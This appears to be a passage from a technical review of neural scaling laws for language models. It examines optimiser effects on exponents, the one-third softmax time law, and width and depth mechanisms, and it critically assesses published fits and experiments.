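If the optimiser changes only the constant in the scaling law, the proportional saving in compute is the same at every scale. If it changes the exponent, the saving grows or shrinks steadily with scale. Reported results conflict. Ramani and Jain cite one comparison in which Muon matched AdamW, the standard version of Adam, with 52 per cent of the compute, and another in which carefully scaled settings kept a 1.4-fold advantage between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage shrank from 1.4-fold in small models to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters.

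Fitting a separate scaling law for each optimiser does not settle the matter, as the exponents from two sets of experiments show.

| Source | AdamW: parameters, data | Muon: parameters, data |
|---|---|---|
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* | 0.16, 0.28 | 0.19, 0.21 |
| Volkova and colleagues | 0.49, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.27 |

The first pair of fits predicts that Muon will do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, with losses of 2.573 and 2.571 respectively at 20 tokens per parameter. But this gap is smaller than the fits' typical errors, which are 0.005 and 0.003.

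The second row comes from *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026). Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues ran over 250 experiments with five optimisers and models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Leaving out a single run could change the fitted constants severalfold, and the exponents shifted to compensate. They therefore gave all optimisers AdamW's exponents and fitted only two factors for each, one for parameter efficiency and one for data efficiency. The parameter factor was close to 1 throughout. Muon used data about 2.1 times as efficiently as AdamW in one family of models and 1.4 times in the other.

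This shared law more than halved the error when predicting 1.5-billion-parameter models from smaller ones. It works well for short extrapolations, but it assumes that the exponents are equal, so it can't be evidence that they are. It also fits the measured runs less closely than the separate laws do. In the simple quadratic model that Volkova and colleagues use to justify it, a faster form of gradient descent changes the time exponent, and they need an extra assumption to make the change one of constant instead.

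Tracking how much compute one optimiser saves over another as scale increases is more sensitive than comparing their fitted exponents. If one optimiser had a compute exponent of 0.16 and another 0.15, no current fit could tell them apart, but the saving would grow 1.6-fold as compute increased a thousandfold. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) found a growing saving of this kind with ADANA, a variant of AdamW. They designed ADANA so that its memory of past gradients lengthens during training, because useful signals in power-law data are spread over ever longer stretches. On transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, its advantage over AdamW grew with scale, until AdamW needed about 1.4 times the compute. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank over the same range.

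This is the best evidence so far that an optimiser can change the exponent for language models, but an advantage that grows over this range could level off beyond it. Most of the runs used small batches of 32 sequences. With batches of 256, ADANA did badly in the smallest models and overtook Muon only in larger ones, so part of the trend in those runs may come from a batch size that did not suit small models.

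### The combination nobody has solved

No published derivation appears to combine learned features, cross-entropy and adaptive steps. The closest results each leave out at least one of them.

| Work | Loss | Optimiser | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues; Ben Arous and colleagues | squared error | gradient flow, SGD | learned |
| *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* | squared error | Adam (experiments only) | learned |
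| Tsiolis and colleagues | cross-entropy | gradient flow, SGD | fixed |
| Chen and colleagues | cross-entropy | gradient descent | fixed |
| Kunstner and Bach | squared error | sign descent | fixed |
| Wang and colleagues | squared error | SignSGD | fixed |
| Li and colleagues | cross-entropy | Muon | fixed |
| Lee and colleagues | cross-entropy | seven, including Adam and Muon | fixed |

The optimiser also seems to affect the learned features themselves. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured the rank of language models' internal representations, roughly the number of directions they use, as the models grew. For rare tokens, the rank grew with an exponent of at least 0.80 under Muon and at most 0.44 under AdamW, whatever the learning rate. These exponents describe the representations, not the loss, but a theory that assumes fixed features cannot explain the difference between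 them.

In the fixed-feature results, SignSGD gains its advantage because the gradient noise is smaller in the slow directions. In the usual teacher-student set-up, inputs vary equally in all directions, so the noise should be about as large for weak features as for strong ones. An adaptive optimiser would then speed up the learning of all features equally and leave the exponents unchanged. In text, rare tokens produce weaker gradients and less noise, so an adaptive optimiser could learn rare features sooner than the two-layer theory predicts, which would raise the time exponent.

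Cross-entropy could also change the effect of feature learning. In the theory of Bordelon and colleagues, feature learning does not improve the exponent on easy tasks because the output weights stop growing. When answers are certain, cross-entropy keeps those weights growing on every task, so the boundary between easy and hard tasks may shift or disappear.

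## Could the exponents come from the network's design and not from the data?

Most of the theories so far trace the exponents to a power law in the data, but a rival theory derives them from the network's design. Liu and Gore call it neural scaling universality, after the term in physics for systems that share exponents despite differing in their details. They argue that a language model's reducible loss has one part inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, one to width, and one to depth, and that the text affects only the coefficients, which set the size of each part. Experiments on small models show that a network's design can determine an exponent. The evidence from language models is weaker, because other exponents fit their losses almost as well.

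### Why softmax could give a one-third time law

In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single softmax layer learns to imitate a fixed teacher layer. Each input is a list of 32 random numbers, and the output is a probability for each of 128 classes. The teacher's distributions are peaked, so one class usually has almost all the probability. To match them, the student needs logits that differ widely. Let ρ be the standard deviation of its logits. (The paper writes β and calls it inverse temperature.)

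1. If the student's weights start small, they soon point in the teacher's directions. After that, mainly their size changes, so ρ describes the student's progress.
2. When ρ is large, the student is nearly certain of the right class on most inputs. Errors remain where the two highest logits almost tie, which means a gap of less than about 1/ρ once the logits are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/ρ, and so is the loss.
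3. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/ρ², and gradient flow gives dρ/dt ∝ 1/ρ².
4. The solution is ρ ∝ t^(1/3), so the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

Halving this part of the loss therefore takes eight times as much training. The argument does not involve the frequency or strength of features. *A boundary-layer mechanism for one-third scaling in online softmax classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) reaches the same exponent with an analysis that includes gradient noise.

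The law holds only while ρ is well above √(2 ln n), where n is the number of classes, and well below the teacher's value. In simulations with a teacher value of 100, the loss was proportional to ρ^(−1.15) and the slope to ρ^(−2.26). Together these imply a time exponent of 0.35, so real systems only approach the limit of 1/3.

Step 2 also assumes that near ties are reasonably common. They are rare in the softmax model of Tsiolis and colleagues, where class frequencies determine the exponent. Softmax and cross-entropy therefore produce the one-third law only with suitable data.

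Language seems to meet the condition on peaked outputs, but not by much. From Hoffmann's loss floor of 1.69, Liu and colleagues estimate that next-token distributions require ρ to be at least 6.87 if the logits are Gaussian. The lower boundary for a language model's vocabulary is about 4.55, which leaves little room for ρ to be both well above 4.55 and well below 6.87. In the Pythia models, ρ grew with an exponent near 1/3 and then levelled off, while the loss kept falling at the same rate, so growing output logits can't explain the later part of training.

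### Attention as the bottleneck

A transformer also uses softmax in each attention head, to divide attention among the earlier tokens. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law As Attention Tries To Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) studied a small model with one softmax in the middle and one at the end. The loss followed the one-third law whenever at least one softmax had to learn peaked distributions. The softmax's position doesn't matter because near ties make almost any smooth measure of error proportional to 1/ρ, including the error that a middle layer passes on to the output.

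In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, many attention heads in the later layers concentrate on a few tokens. The logits of some heads kept growing with an exponent near 1/3 after the output logits had levelled off. Liu and colleagues then trained a 160-million-parameter model to match the logits of a trained model using squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. The output logits stopped growing, but the logits of some attention heads kept growing, and the loss still fell with an exponent of about 1/3 at the end of training.

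This rules out the output layer as the only bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that attention causes the power law, because the attention logits could grow as the loss falls without causing the fall. A direct test would stop the logits from growing, or replace softmax attention, and check whether the exponent changes.

### Width and superposition

The width law comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). Their network is trained to compress a long list of features into m dimensions and then reconstruct it. Feature k appears in a fraction of examples proportional to k^(−2s) (the paper writes 2s as α). The researchers could make the network store features in either of two ways by adjusting weight decay.

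With strong weight decay, the network represents each of the m most common features in its own dimension and drops the others. The loss is then the total frequency of the dropped features, which falls as m^(−(2s−1)), as in the additive model.

With negative weight decay, which pushes the feature vectors towards length one, the network stores all the features in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Reading one feature then picks up some of the others. If many vectors share m dimensions, where m is the network's width, and spread out as evenly as possible, their squared overlaps are about 1/m, or 0.001 for m = 1,000. Doubling the width halves this interference, so the loss falls as 1/m. In simulations, the loss approximately followed 1/m whether the feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or in a straight line. Without superposition, only the power-law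 frequencies gave a power-law loss.

The feature distribution still matters when frequencies fall steeply. Only about m²/2 vectors can keep their overlaps this small, and the rarer features beyond that number interfere more. If these rarer features dominate, the loss falls as m^(−2(2s−1)). In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that the exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(2s−1), but they did not derive this rule. Under it, the exponent stays at 1 for s below 0.75 and depends on the data above that, reaching 2 at s = 1. They find that token frequencies have 2s near 1, or s near 0.5, which puts language in the constant range if tokens are the relevant features.

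In four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the squared overlaps in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m. The fitted width exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. Shi and colleagues object that measurements of the output layer do not identify the mechanism behind the loss of the whole network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. The wider models in these families are also usually deeper, so some of the improvement fitted to width alone may come from depth.

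### Depth and averaging

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways a network could use its layers. Each layer could add a new level of abstraction, the layers could follow a smooth path in small steps, or many layers could make similar corrections whose errors partly cancel.

Averaging across layers gives the inverse-depth law. If H layers estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the error of their average is proportional to 1/√H. Near its minimum, the loss is proportional to the square of this error, or 1/H. If the layers instead take small steps along a smooth path, each step has an error of about 1/H². H independent errors of this size add up to about H^(−3/2), so the loss falls faster, as H^(−3).

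In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the middle layers changed the internal state of 99.6 per cent of tokens by similar small amounts. In deeper models, each layer made a smaller change, roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth. This is evidence against a new level of abstraction at every layer. Changes in neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against the internal state following a smooth path through the layers. Layers could still specialise more loosely, in groups that perform different functions, with averaging within each group.

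Liu and colleagues also trained networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When the teacher's layers were unrelated, the depth exponent was close to 1. When they were identical, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose from about 1 to 3 as training converged. But with peaked outputs, training was so slow that the exponent stayed near 1 even when the teacher's layers were identical. Language models also have peaked outputs, so their inverse-depth law could reflect unfinished training instead of averaging. Liu and colleagues think this unlikely, but concede they cannot rule out other mechanisms.

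### One-third for size and one-sixth for compute

Combining the three laws, Liu and Gore write the reducible loss as

L − E = c_t/t^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_H/H

where c_t, c_m and c_H are the coefficients. A transformer has about N = 12m²H parameters, so at a fixed size, making it 1 per cent wider means making it about 2 per cent shallower. The width term falls by 1 per cent and the depth term rises by 2 per cent. At the best shape these changes cancel, so the width term is twice the depth term, and m/H = c_m/(2c_H). Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), and their combined loss falls as N^(−1/3).

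With a constant learning rate and batch size, and no repeated data, training time is proportional to the number of tokens D. The data term is then proportional to D^(−1/3). Since the exponents for N and D are equal, both should grow as C^(1/2) with compute, and the loss falls as

C^(−1/6)

Halving the reducible loss takes twice the width, twice the depth and eight times the tokens. That is eight times the parameters and 64 times the compute.

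The theory predicts these numbers without fitting an exponent, which is its main attraction. It explains why the measured exponents for parameters and data are often close, and why optimal model size grows roughly as C^0.5. It also explains why the network's shape seems to matter so little. For the Chinchilla runs, the estimated best ratio of width to depth is 64, but any ratio between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 per cent.

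### How strong is the evidence from the fits?

Liu and Gore tested the laws on three sets of language models. In their main fits, they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients and the floor. They also ran fits with free exponents:

| Models | Left out | Free exponents | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 8 models at 13 checkpoints each | the first one or two checkpoints | time: 0.31 to 0.37, from four models | 0.33 |
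| Chinchilla, 245 runs | the 10 runs with the least data | width: 0.87 ± 0.06; depth: 0.97 ± 0.20; data: 0.34 ± 0.01 | 1; 1; 0.33 |
| Farseer, 404 runs | the 80 runs with the highest loss | parameters: 0.30 ± 0.01; data: 0.349 ± 0.009 | 0.33; 0.33 |

A good fit with fixed exponents is a weak test, because adjusting the floor and the coefficients can offset much of the error from a wrong exponent. Fitting the exponents freely is a more informative test. The fitted values are close to the predictions, although the Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors too low and the Farseer parameter exponent is about three too low.

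The stated errors also understate the real uncertainty. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* earlier fitted the same formula to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and found exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data. The data exponents from the two fits, 0.30 and 0.34, differ by 0.04, although each has a stated error of 0.01.

Liu and Gore left out short runs, which is reasonable because the laws are meant to hold only for large, well-trained models. But they chose how many runs to drop by minimising the uncertainty of the fixed-exponent fit, which can favour runs that agree with the formula. This choice may matter a lot. Videau and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the Farseer grid and found a data exponent of 0.24 instead of 0.35, with a much lower floor, though different fitting methods could account for part of the gap.

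The theory would pass some of the other checks almost automatically. On the Chinchilla and Farseer runs, optimal model size grew as C^0.51 and C^0.52, but any theory with equal exponents for size and data predicts C^0.5. Liu and Gore also found those optima using curves with exponents already set to 1/3. The Pythia test of width and depth fits three constants to the final losses of only six models.

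The time exponent has the best support. Four models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters gave similar values, and the curves for different sizes nearly coincided once the floor was removed. But an additive model with s = 0.6 also has a time exponent of 1/3 under gradient flow. The two theories differ in whether the exponent should change with the data.

### Early and late training

The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues derived from text matched those of small language models without any fitting. Liu and Gore read these exponents as lying between 0.14 and 0.19, and a universal exponent of 1/3 cannot explain the match. They suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat and softmax is nearly linear, so the data determine the exponent. Later, the predicted distributions become peaked and the one-third law applies.

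*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law As Attention Tries To Concentrate* points instead to the loss floor, which Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract. If the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 1/3 and makes up 54 per cent of the total, the total falls with an exponent of about 0.18. The two sides could then disagree partly because one measured the reducible loss and the other measured the total.

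The two explanations make different predictions for the same runs. If the stage of training matters, the reducible loss should fall slowly at first and then steepen when attention or the outputs become peaked. If the floor is responsible, subtracting it from the loss should give an exponent near 1/3 even for small data sets. Neither explains why the text-based theory also correctly predicted how loss curves for different context lengths line up after rescaling. The one-third law makes no prediction about context length.

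### Changing the data while keeping the design

The cleanest way to separate the theories is to change the data's power law and leave the network alone. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* reports an experiment in which the researchers gave either the inputs or the teacher's weights a power-law spectrum and varied its exponent. With softmax and cross-entropy, the loss always approached the one-third law. When they removed the softmax and trained on squared error, the loss fell exponentially for inputs with equal variances. For inputs whose variances fell as k^(−2), the time exponent was close to 0.5, which Worschech and Rosenow's formula also predicts.

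In this layer, whether the data's power law matters depends on the network's design. However, the model had only 32 input dimensions and extremely peaked targets, and the study varied the spectrum of the inputs. Most additive models of language instead assume that separate skills vary in frequency.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, ran a similar comparison for depth. They used the same kind of prompts as Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, varied the spectra of the inputs and of the linear rules, and compared linear attention with softmax attention on two tasks:

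| Task | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the output of the matching input | power law in depth, with an exponent that depends on the data | solved by one layer |
| Average the outputs of the two most similar inputs | loss levels off after one or two layers | exponent near 1 for every spectrum tested |

Linear attention learned strong input directions first and needed more layers for weak ones. Softmax attention could pick out the relevant examples directly, so it learned strong and weak directions at similar rates. This undermines the strong-before-weak ordering that additive theories rely on.

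The inverse-depth result comes partly from the model's design, though. In the main softmax model, every layer reads the same unchanged prompt, and the output is the average of the layers' predictions. The loss is therefore exactly a shared error plus a second term divided by H, and the experiment shows that the shared error and the numerator of the second term both settle to constants in deep networks. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of the inverse-depth law in versions closer to a standard transformer, but they did not test it on real text.

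In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained transformers on random walks whose correlations followed no power law, and the losses still followed power laws. A power law in the data is therefore not necessary for one in the loss. This result is weaker than universality, which also requires the exponent to stay the same across different data.

### Changing the design while keeping the data

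Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They trained several kinds of transformer on the same collection of web text and tuned each one separately. One variant normalises the internal state between blocks of layers and adds back an early representation of the input. Another also deepens the network partway through training by copying its middle layers.

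The researchers calculated how much more compute a standard transformer would need to match each variant's loss. This ratio keeps rising with scale only if the variant has a better exponent. Between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, it rose from 1.12 to 1.25 for the variant with normalisation, and from 1.30 to 1.55 for the one that also grew during training. Adding layers without these changes gave a constant ratio of about 1.08. Recursion, which applies the same layers repeatedly, needed more compute than separate weights, by a factor that did not grow with scale.

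The trend held in a larger test on a second text collection. A growing model that reached 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times as much compute as the largest run used in the fits, did slightly better than predicted. The gain also depends on tuning. The improvement from normalisation disappeared with the standard transformer's settings, which could explain why earlier comparisons missed such effects.

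These changes in the exponent are small. The rising ratios imply that the compute exponent was about 2 per cent higher with normalisation and 4 per cent higher with both normalisation and growth. If the standard exponent were 0.167, the growing model's would be about 0.173. As with the optimiser comparisons, such a difference would be hard to detect with separate scaling-law fits, and the advantage could level off beyond the range tested.

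The result counts against any theory in which the data alone determine the compute exponent. It does not contradict Cagnetta and colleagues, who predict only the data exponent. It also raises doubts about universality, because Liu and Gore expected looped transformers and new kinds of connections between layers to change only the coefficients, as long as the underlying mechanisms stayed the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that later layers of a standard transformer contribute less and less as the network gets deeper, and that normalisation restores some of their effect. If so, useful depth grows more slowly than the number of layers, and the inverse-depth law can only be approximate.

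### A test on language-like data

The random hierarchy model, the artificial grammar of Cagnetta and colleagues, would allow a sharper comparison because its predicted data exponent can be set in advance. With 32 symbols and groups of two, the formula gives 0.75 for four synonyms per symbol, 0.33 for eight and 0.13 for sixteen. Universality predicts about 0.33 in all three cases once the network's softmax layers have to learn peaked distributions. Only the four- and sixteen-synonym cases could separate the theories, because both predict about the same value for eight.

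A test of whether the exponents come from the network's design would have to use each example only once, so that training time and data grow together, and continue until the attention logits grow as predicted. Repeating the test with linear attention would show whether softmax causes any common exponent.
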